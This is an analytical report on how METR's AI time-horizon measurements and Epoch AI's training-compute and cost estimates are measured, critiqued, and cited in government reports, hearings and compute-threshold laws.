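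METR's note on the limits of the method said that, given these error bars, the true horizon could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that there was little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Time Horizon 1.1 changed the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

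The slope of the trend is more certain than any single point on it, partly because METR tests all the models on the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor. On a logarithmic chart, that moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

The wide range of the data also makes the doubling time less sensitive to errors in individual horizons. Growth from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes is about 11.7 doublings. If o3's true horizon were twice as long, there would be 12.7 doublings, and the doubling time calculated from those two endpoints would fall by only 8%. For the same reason, it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

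Measurement errors affect recent trends more. On Time Horizon 1.1, the growth from the first GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) to Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) is only about 6.5 doublings, so if Opus 4.5's time horizon were off by a factor of two, the growth rate would change by about 15%. An error that grows with task length would also change the slope of the trend line. The note credits Tom Cunningham of METR with pointing out that most of the longest tasks have no measured human completion times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low.

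### Modelling choices

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Soon after, it published a study of how other analysis choices would change the results. Most reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way | Not given separately |
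| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for many recent models |
| Noise in task lengths | Down about 30%, plausibly 0–60% | Up about 20%, plausibly 0–50% |

The curve's shape affects the estimate because agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve can only fit these failures by becoming flatter everywhere, which lengthens the 50% horizon. METR showed this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the changed results were better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

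Task lengths are very noisy. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of its own estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, which would exaggerate the horizons of the best models. Capping every task's length at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

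Some of these effects can add up. When METR removed the public tasks and adjusted for noise, its standard curve gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original 12 hours. METR warned against relying on the adjusted figure because the noise correction is itself an extrapolation. It found that reasonable choices generally kept the results within the published intervals, and it considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

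Statisticians have also questioned whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between the two. The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

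One possible reason is that, in METR's recordings of tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, frontier models passed through most of the flat stretch, so the horizon trend for those years may overstate how quickly the models improved.

### Are the human times too long?

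Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the data on how long humans take to complete the tasks is so poor that it is "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from the benchmark. METR did not comment before the article came out, but it has discussed most of the same problems in its own publications.

Witkin's first complaint is about the people METR timed. METR recruited the HCAST participants mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the tasks in the 2025 paper had only about three successful attempts each. METR accepts that its participants were not typical and that top engineers at AI companies would be faster. It says in its defence that it applied the same standard throughout, which matters more for a trend than for a single horizon.

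Witkin also objects that METR paid people $50–$100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. METR also offered bonuses, including one for the fastest person on each task, worth the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent. Witkin considers this too uncertain to matter, but the chance of a bonus could be worth more than the extra pay from working slowly. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone earning $75 an hour could win $300 for being fastest. A one-in-three chance of that is worth $100, while an extra hour of slow work pays $75. Kwa and colleagues had noticed a different problem, that the pay encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

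METR counts only successful attempts when it measures how long a task takes people. It left out failures because many had causes that wouldn't affect an AI agent, such as boredom or a lack of expertise. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and often in less than half of the attempts at the longer ones. If slower people are more likely to give up, the remaining times are too short, and METR underestimates what AI agents can do.

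Witkin's strongest evidence comes from METR. It asked contractors to fix problems in its software that its staff had already fixed. The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Witkin concludes that the human times, and therefore the horizons, are inflated.

METR agrees that its times are probably too long for a professional doing familiar work. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. In the test on METR's own code, the AI agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. This supports METR's interpretation, although the test used only a handful of problems and three models. An official who wants to know how much of an experienced employee's work an agent could do should assume a much shorter horizon.

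The errors could also change the trend. Witkin argues that specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make horizons grow more slowly. For a rough calculation, suppose the time estimates are right for two-second tasks but ten times too long for tasks of around two hours. Growth from GPT-2 to o3 would then be 8.4 doublings instead of 11.7, and a seven-month doubling time would become almost ten months. Progress would still be exponential, but forecasts several years ahead would change a lot.

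Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

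That is good evidence against the claim that the human times make the trend meaningless, but it doesn't rule out the kind of error Witkin describes, in which the bias depends on task length. The doubling time could also change if METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had, and asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Are the tasks a fair sample?

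Only a small part of the suite determines a frontier model's horizon at any time, because the model passes nearly all the short tasks and fails nearly all the long ones. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most during 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. METR acknowledges in its note that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem, and Time Horizon 1.1 was partly a response to this.

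Witkin raises the possibility that models have seen the answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could confirm were in the original benchmark, 11 had public solutions and another 10 used public tasks without public solutions.

METR tested for this by removing the tasks it counts as public, about 15% of Time Horizon 1.1. Most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, which includes a task that Opus 4.5 had failed on every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the high scores are genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change a model's horizon. The test removed a smaller share of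 the tasks than Witkin's count, so it reduces the concern about leaked answers but doesn't rule them out.

Researchers' choice of tasks also introduces bias. METR mostly builds tasks that current models fail but might manage within a year or two, and a program must be able to score them. AI companies train their models on problems that a program can score, so METR's tasks may resemble the models' training more than ordinary work does.

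Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or no way to check an answer. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, success rates fell by about eight percentage points for each extra point of messiness. Witkin points out that no model in the study passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

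METR replies that AI models do worse on messier tasks but improve on them no more slowly. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. The result supports this within the range METR tested, but even the messier half was tidy compared with most professional work.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which need judgement that a program can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on these than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

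## Where do governments cite the compute and cost figures?

By October 2023, the UK government was using Epoch's figures to help explain why AI had improved so quickly. Later official reports give much the same explanation with newer numbers. They say that developers use far more computing power each year to train their best models, mainly because they spend far more money on it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also written amounts of training compute into law, though the legal texts do not cite Epoch as the source.

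### Growth in training compute

The official growth figure has changed across four government-backed reports. The UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper, for the 2023 Bletchley summit. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* followed in May 2024, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025. Bengio and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. The table converts each report's figures to yearly growth.

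| Date of report | Growth in training compute | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 55 million-fold in a decade | 5.9 times |
| October 2023 (in a note) | Spending triples each year and the price of compute falls by about 30% | 4.3 times |
| May 2024 | Ten-billion-fold from 2010 to 2023 | 5.9 times |
| May 2024 | Doubles about every six months | 4 times |
| January 2025 | Fourfold a year | 4 times |
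| February 2026 | Fivefold a year | 5 times |

The UK government cited two sources for the factor of 55 million: *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, and a 2023 study of training costs by Cottier. It used the figure to argue that AI's progress came from improvements in compute, data and algorithms rather than from a single breakthrough, and that a limit on any one of the three was therefore unlikely to stop progress altogether.

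The same paper reprinted Epoch's chart of the compute behind OpenAI's GPT models. It also claimed that each year better algorithms had roughly halved the compute that vision and language models needed. Part of its evidence for language models was an analysis that Epoch had not yet published, so readers could not check it.

The two growth rates in the UK paper are hard to reconcile. A developer who each year spends three times as much on compute that costs 30% less gets about 4.3 times as much of it (3/0.7). Over a decade, compute would grow about 2 million-fold, well short of the paper's figure of 55 million-fold. The larger figure probably compares a small early model with one of the largest recent ones, because the paper describes a change from systems trained by single researchers for a few pounds to systems trained by companies for many millions. The slower rate applies to frontier models,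 so it is the better guide to how fast the largest training runs were growing.

GO-Science was more cautious about numbers in a companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. It reported that leading companies would probably train their next models with about ten times as much compute. That increase would take 16 to 19 months at the main paper's two growth rates. But it called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool", because forecasts depend on assumptions and can leave out factors such as regulation and public acceptance.

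The Interim Report has a similar mismatch within a single paragraph. Its six-month doubling time implies 67-million-fold growth over 13 years, but it also reports ten-billion-fold growth, about 150 times as much. The larger figure compares the average notable model of 2010, at about 10^15 FLOP, with Inflection-2, at 10^25 FLOP, the largest model of 2023 whose developer had published its compute. Both figures can be correct, but only the doubling time describes how a consistent group of models grew. The report adds that there was too little data to tell whether the trend had changed during the 2020s.

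These figures are clearly based on Epoch's data. The report reprints Epoch's chart of training compute "with the kind permission of Epoch AI" and cites the same source for the chart and the doubling time. It uses the trend to show that spending mattered more than better hardware. A dollar bought 50 to 200 times as much compute as it had 15 years earlier, but that increase was tiny compared with the growth in training compute.

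According to the chart's caption, Epoch's estimates could be off by a factor of two, or five for recent models with undisclosed compute, such as GPT-4. Under the confidence grades Epoch has used since June 2024, the GPT-4 estimate could be off by a factor of about 30. The caption gave no confidence level, so the two ranges may not be directly comparable. Still, an official who relied on the caption would have thought the GPT-4 figure much more precise than Epoch's later grade suggests.

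The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* kept the fourfold rate but changed the label from compute for training to compute for *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage. In 2023, the UK government wrote that pre-training used nearly all the compute, so the distinction made little difference then. It matters more now because developers are putting more compute into the later stages, and a figure for pre-training alone leaves out that growth.

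The 2025 edition concluded that developers could probably keep up the pace until about 2030, but that it was unclear how much more capable the extra compute would make the models. It forecast that the largest runs would use roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the end of 2026. The largest run in Epoch's database, for Grok 4, used about 25 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

The growth figure rose from fourfold a year in the 2025 edition to fivefold in the 2026 edition, more likely because the editions cover different groups of models than because growth sped up. The 2025 edition describes a decade of "cutting-edge" models, while the 2026 edition describes "the most compute-intensive" ones. Epoch also switched to a different group of models when its summary figure changed from "4-5x" to "5x".

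Bengio and colleagues also reprinted an Epoch chart, with a caption stating that the largest training runs had "likely exceeded" 10^26 FLOP. Unlike the caption in the interim report, this one gives no error range. Their projections for 2030 also differ within a single chapter. In the summary, they project that compute will grow 125-fold, which is equivalent to three years of fivefold annual growth. In the chapter itself, they project growth of about 3,000-fold, which is equivalent to five years at that rate.

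### What official reports say about cost

In its 2023 paper, the UK government put the total cost of developing the most capable models in the tens of millions of pounds. It expected the cost to reach hundreds of millions soon, or even billions. Its sources were Cottier's study and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which was raising money to train such models.

The government also warned in the paper that developers would need to spend "hundreds of billions of pounds" on a single training run to sustain the recent pace beyond 2030. In a note, it explained that GPT-4's compute had reportedly cost $50 million and that spending was tripling each year, so a run would cost $150 billion after seven more years. But tripling seven times multiplies the cost by 2,187, which gives $109 billion, or about £90 billion at the time. Even $150 billion was only about £120 billion, well below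 the "hundreds of billions" in the main text.

The growth rate matters even more than the arithmetic. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, $50 million becomes about $23 billion in seven years, less than a quarter of what tripling gives. The 2024 rate covers amortised hardware and energy costs, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, the gap shows that a seven-year cost projection is too sensitive to the assumed growth rate to be relied on heavily.

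By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost $1–10 billion. They used these figures to explain why progress might slow. If AI products do not earn enough to justify ever larger training runs, companies may stop increasing their spending, and training compute would then grow more slowly than fivefold a year.

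The $500 million figure is plausible. With Denain and Wu's method, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that sum pays for about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which fits the report's statement that the largest runs had probably passed 10^26. But it is a poor guide to the cost of frontier models in general, since Kaplan's figures imply that most of Anthropic's 2026 models cost less than $225 million to train on the same assumptions. The figure also leaves out experiments and other research, which account for most of companies' R&D compute spending.

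### Energy, investment and location

Energy officials have reason to follow these numbers because larger training runs need more electricity. Both the Interim Report and the January 2025 edition estimate that the energy used to power training chips grows threefold a year. This figure is probably derived from the compute trend rather than measured separately. If compute grows fourfold and chips become 1.3 times as efficient each year, as both reports estimate, energy use grows by a factor of 4/1.3, or about three. If so, any error in the compute trend would carry over to the energy trend.

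Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) lists the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (April 2025) among the notable citations of Epoch's work. Also in 2025, the energy research organisation EPRI commissioned a report from Epoch on how much power AI training would need. Epoch's staff took part in the UK government's first AI Energy Council that year.

Epoch also lists a citation in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a US Federal Reserve staff note from October 2025. The list is evidence that an energy agency and a central bank's staff cited Epoch, but it gives only the titles and dates of the two documents, not which figures they used or how much their conclusions depended on them.

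The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses Epoch's data to show how much companies are investing and earning. One chart shows capital spending by five large technology companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) rising from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026. Another shows the annual revenue of leading AI companies rising from about $2 billion to more than $70 billion.

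The panel treats the first of these trends as a measure of "compute investment". This measure is too broad because the companies' $770 billion in capital spending also pays for things such as Amazon's warehouses, though a fivefold rise in only three years probably still reflects AI. The revenue figure is an annual rate based on recent sales rather than a full year's total, so it would overstate actual revenue while sales are growing quickly.

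The report states that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of chips that work together), followed by China with 15%. The panel's source is *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim; Rahman also co-wrote Epoch's 2024 study of training costs. In a chart caption, however, the panel describes the United States as hosting close to 75% of *global* AI computing capacity. The evidence for this broader claim is weaker, because small or secret clusters might be spread differently across countries.

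The United Nations panel uses these shares to argue that a few countries and companies control AI, while most others depend on systems they cannot build or inspect. It supports the same argument with counts from the *AI Index*, an annual report by Stanford University. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions produced 35, and institutions in the rest of the world produced 13. The *AI Index* reprints Epoch's data, and "notable" is Epoch's category, so these counts probably come from Epoch's database too.

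The share of clusters and the count of models may therefore not be entirely independent evidence, even though the panel cites different sources for them. Both could miss Chinese systems for the same reason, for example if Chinese companies disclosed less than American ones.

### How the figures reach officials

The *AI Index* is one of the main ways that data from Epoch's database reaches governments. Stanford's researchers copy published charts, and in 2025 they also commissioned short analyses from Epoch. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told Epoch that colleagues at the *AI Index* used its material extensively. Bommasani was also in the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

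Epoch has even closer links to that report. Ho and Davidson were in the writing group, and Bengio and colleagues list Sevilla and Denain among the informal reviewers. These people know the weaknesses of Epoch's data, so they could correct mistakes in how the writers used it, but they were not independent judges of whether the writers should rely on it.

The reports can cite studies that have not been through peer review, the checking by other researchers that comes before journal publication. The Interim Report's criteria include whether a source describes its methods clearly, discusses objections and points out limitations. The writers can therefore use Epoch's website and database, which Epoch updates much faster than a journal could, but they have to judge the quality of the estimates themselves.

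Epoch AI says its paid work for governments in 2025 included consultations for the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, and short data analyses for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its report on the year does not describe what the consultations covered, so they show that Epoch had access to officials but not that it influenced any particular decision.

Epoch's briefings to American and British officials that year were unpaid. Members of Congress heard theirs at a conference organised by the Aspen Institute.

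Epoch's data also reaches governments through think tanks. Philip Fox, a core writer of the 2026 Safety Report, told Epoch about a separate report on Germany's strategy for AI computing power. Fox's team relied heavily on Epoch's database of chip clusters to compare Germany with other countries, and the report informed conversations with senior German policymakers. A search of German government documents for Epoch's name could miss this use of its data.

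Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that all camps in Washington's AI debate trusted its work. Epoch chose this comment and the others for a document that also asked for $3 million in donations, so they are better evidence of who uses the data than of what Washington as a whole thinks of it.

Many of these publications take their figures from the same database, so an overestimate of recent frontier models' compute could appear in the Safety Report, the *AI Index* and a think tank's advice to ministers at the same time.

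### Compute thresholds in law

The EU, the US federal government, California and New York have all used training compute to decide which AI models need closer attention.

| Rule | Threshold | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 operations | Developers had to report training plans and safety tests to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings duties to test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
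| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Developers must publish safety information, with extra duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 operations | Large developers must have safety plans and report serious incidents |

The US order also had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York later adopted its general threshold of 10^26.

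None of the four texts credits Epoch with its threshold. Officials could have consulted Epoch's data, which the UK government was already citing in October 2023, the month of the US order, but this doesn't show that they did. Epoch's paid consultation with the EU AI Office took place in 2025, after the EU had adopted its threshold, so it cannot have helped set the original number. Epoch's documented role is to estimate which models exceed the thresholds.

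*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains why lawmakers might use compute to decide which models to regulate. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, while a model's abilities only become clear later. A company that rents out chips can help verify the amount without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Compute also roughly tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. The paper's main reservation is that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models that use a lot of it may be fairly harmless and some that use little may be dangerous.

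The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* contains good evidence for this reservation. It cites a review of 16 ways to improve a model after pre-training, such as giving it tools or better instructions. These methods generally needed less than 1% of the original training compute but improved performance about as much as using five times the training compute would. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, even though its total compute would be well below the EU's threshold.

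A newer model can also be better than an older one despite using less compute. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which did better on a range of benchmarks. They also describe *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can give the new model some of the stronger model's abilities for a small fraction of the original cost. A regulator that looked only at training compute could give too little attention to models built this way.

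### How many models exceed the thresholds?

The EU set its threshold of 10^25 FLOP near the top of the range of training compute for 2023 models. Inflection-2, the largest model of that year with published compute, used about that much, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about twice as much. Epoch has since identified 33 models that probably meet the threshold. Not all of them necessarily have legal duties, because the count includes image and video generators, for instance, and the law applies only to general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU.

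Models above 10^26 FLOP are much harder to count. Epoch's largest estimate, for Grok 4, is five times that threshold, but many estimates for models with undisclosed compute could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that there are fewer models above the threshold than outsiders had thought. The American thresholds may therefore miss some very capable models.

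Whether a law applies depends on how much compute the developer actually used, not on Epoch's estimate. The developer knows that figure, and Epoch usually does not. Regulators can still use Epoch's list to work out which companies to ask. An estimate far above or below the legal threshold is good evidence of whether a model exceeds it, but an estimate within a factor of about three is weak evidence.

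More models will pass a fixed threshold as computing power becomes cheaper. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million under Denain and Wu's middle assumptions. If a dollar continues to buy 49% more performance each year, the same run will cost about $10 million after two years and less than $5 million after four. By then, many companies far from the frontier could afford to train a model that the EU presumes to pose a systemic risk.

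If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they take only about 17 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds. A threshold that covers no existing model when lawmakers write it can apply to the leading companies soon after it takes effect.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, a run of that size costs between $120 million and $560 million, so the cost condition would have excluded few models at first. If compute got cheaper at Epoch's estimated rate, the least expensive run of that size would cost about $80 million a year later and would no longer be covered.

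Over time, cheaper chips would therefore have brought more models above the compute threshold but taken more of them below the cost threshold. The EU chose a different way to keep its law up to date, which lets the European Commission change the figure of 10^25 without passing a new act and designate a model below that figure as a systemic risk.

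## Where do governments cite METR's time horizons?

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and a government-backed report cited them within seven months. Three more had cited them by July 2026, mostly as evidence that AI agents could do more work without human help than a year or two earlier. The horizons they give for the best agents range from 25 minutes to 12 hours, partly because METR kept testing newer models and partly because the reports use different success rates.

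### METR's submission to the US government

METR told the US government about its main result four days before publishing it, when the Trump administration asked the public for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), dated 15 March, previewed "forthcoming research" in which the time horizon had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes. That was a cautious summary, since doubling every seven months for five years gives about 380-fold growth.

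METR also told the government in its submission that, if the trend continued, AI systems would handle month-long tasks at least as well as human experts within five years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR blog post that launched the measure on 19 March, projected only that agents would complete "a large fraction of software tasks" that take people days or weeks. The submission gave no success rate and did not limit the projection to software, so officials who read only the submission got a stronger claim than the public did.

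METR used the trend to support its requests that the government help AI companies protect their models from theft, lead the writing of standards for measuring dangerous abilities, prepare for closer oversight of the largest training runs, and track how far companies had automated their own research. It wanted the standards to cover working alone for long periods, among other abilities. Such a standard could have led officials to expect companies to report a measure like the time horizon, rather than just quoting it themselves.

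The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, does not appear to cite METR or use time horizons. It does call for the federal government to test frontier models for national security risks and work with developers on security, both of which METR had recommended. But other respondents, including some AI companies, had made similar recommendations, so the overlap is only weak evidence that METR influenced the plan.

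### Time horizons in official reports

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) used METR's time horizons in the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a short supplement they issued because they thought the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report. They used time horizons again in the full edition of February 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also used them in June, as did the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel in July.

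| Report | Figure | Success rate | Source | Point it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | From 18 minutes to over two hours in a year | 50% | "One benchmark", with numbered references | Agents are becoming more autonomous |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Just over two hours, and 25 minutes | 50% and 80% | Numbered references | Agents still struggle with long tasks |
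| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | About 30 minutes, doubling every seven months | 80% | METR's 2025 paper | Agents have improved rapidly |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | From about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 | About 50% | METR and Epoch AI | AI has changed a great deal since 2023 |
| Government Office for Science, annex | Doubling about every seven months | Not stated | Two METR publications from 2025 | Agents are becoming more autonomous in many domains |
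| United Nations, July 2026, summary | Doubling every four to seven months | Not stated | "One study" | Agents are improving rapidly |
| United Nations, July 2026, chart | Doubling every 6.6 months, then every 4.6 | Not stated | METR's data, in a chart adapted from Epoch AI | Progress may be speeding up |

The key points of the Safety Report's October update give a time horizon of over two hours at a 50% success rate, while the February publication's list of key developments gives about half an hour at an 80% success rate. Using the higher success rate makes the horizon about five times shorter, so a reader who compared the two figures without checking the rates could think that agents had become worse.

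The February list also describes half-hour tasks as ones that agents "can now reliably complete", without giving the success rate. The rate of 80%, which means one failure in every five attempts, appears only in the chapters, along with a comment that it probably falls short of what many workplaces need.

Bengio and colleagues use METR's measurements in two neighbouring chapters. In the chapter on current capabilities, they write that reliable automation of long tasks "remains infeasible", because the best systems succeed only half the time on tasks that take people just over two hours. The chapter on the years to 2030 uses the measurements to show progress since 2019, when AI systems could manage only tasks that take people a few seconds. Both uses are fair, because agents can improve quickly and still be too unreliable for most long jobs.

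GO-Science uses the time-horizon measure to explain why its 2023 scenarios needed replacing. It names METR in the main text, which makes the figure easier to trace than in the Safety Report. The 12-hour figure it cites is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR first reported about 14.5 hours and lowered this to 12.0 after correcting a mistake in March 2026. GO-Science therefore used the corrected figure but gave no confidence interval. In an explainer for policy readers, Fox warns that the 12-hour figure is probably noisy.

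Claims about AI progress outside software became firmer between October and June. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues described the evidence for similar trends outside software as preliminary. Some data suggested that AI systems were improving at similar rates in using a computer by sight and in self-driving, but they performed worse in those areas and the evidence was less robust. GO-Science wrote in its annex, without those caveats, that the ability to complete long tasks was doubling about every seven months "across many domains".

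Both publications that GO-Science cites for this claim date from 2025, so the evidence had not obviously improved between the two statements. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says the group had tried its method on computer use, mathematics contests, scientific questions, questions about videos, autonomous driving and simulated robotics. Both statements probably rest on this work.

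### Different growth rates from the same tests

GO-Science gives two figures that imply very different rates of growth. The first is a rise in time horizons from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months. That is a 180-fold increase, or about one doubling every 3.1 months. The second, in the annex, is a doubling time of seven months, at which 4 minutes would have grown to only about 39 minutes over the same period.

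The choice of starting date explains part of the gap. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the best models had barely improved on this measure by March 2024. Counting from GPT-4's release instead gives a doubling time of 4.6 months. The seven-month doubling time is longer because it comes from METR's original paper, which covers models from 2019 to early 2025 and misses most of the recent growth.

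The Safety Report has a milder version of the same problem. Its October update described growth from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which implies a doubling time of 4.4 months or less. Four months later, the same team wrote that the 80% horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years. The long-run average can be right even if the latest year was faster, and the one-year rate is much less certain because it is based on only two models. But the difference matters for planning, because horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold in a year, while those in the October update had grown more than sixfold.

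The UN panel presents the change most clearly, though only in a chart, which shows horizons doubling every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months since then. Yearly growth therefore rose from about 3.5-fold to 6.1-fold. The panel's summary gives the doubling time as "every four to seven months". The shorter times describe recent models and the longer ones describe earlier models, but a reader could easily take the range for uncertainty about one steady rate.

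The chart also shows Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. The ECI combines roughly 40 benchmarks, so it is evidence that the speed-up is not limited to METR's tasks. The two measures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI produced the original chart for both and they cover many of the same models.

### Hearings and debates

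Ministers have answered questions in the UK Parliament about the speed of AI progress with evidence other than METR's time horizons. On 26 January 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported "a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the past 18 months" (Hansard, 2026). A minister has good reason to prefer the government's own institute as a source.

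On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked the government when it thought superintelligence would arrive. The minister, Lord Leong, replied that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). He did not name the experts, so nobody can check their methods, and the public learns even less about the evidence than it would from a time horizon.

Three weeks after GO-Science published its scenarios, the MP Charlie Maynard cited them at a hearing of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He read out GO-Science's finding that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention" and asked what action would be proportionate. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that existential risk was "a pretty low-probability scenario" but that the government took it seriously because the impact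 would be so high.

Narayan was giving a personal or departmental view, not a finding from the scenarios. GO-Science had said that estimating the likelihood of each scenario was outside the scope of its work. Another MP, Justin Madders, asked whether the business department favoured one of the five scenarios. The business minister Blair McDougall did not choose one and talked about rules that would attract investment.

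METR's data influenced the hearing only indirectly, as one of many sources behind the scenarios discussed there. No one mentioned METR or a time horizon. An MP quoted a warning, a minister accepted part of it, and the committee reached no conclusion at that session.

The Department of Health and Social Care used the scenarios in its planning. According to the case study in GO-Science's report, the department assumed as a baseline that AI would be highly capable, and tested its policies against only the three scenarios with the most capable systems. Health officials could use those scenarios without knowing METR's figure or that it covers mainly software tasks.

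### Why the measure spread

Officials can understand a time horizon without knowing anything about the test behind it, because they already think about work in hours and days. *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI*, a paper from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, calls METR's measure "clear" and "intuitive" and emphasizes that it compares AI directly with people. Most benchmark scores need more explanation. For example, the United Nations panel reports that the best score on the Humanity's Last Exam test rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, but readers can't tell what that means without knowing how hard the questions are.

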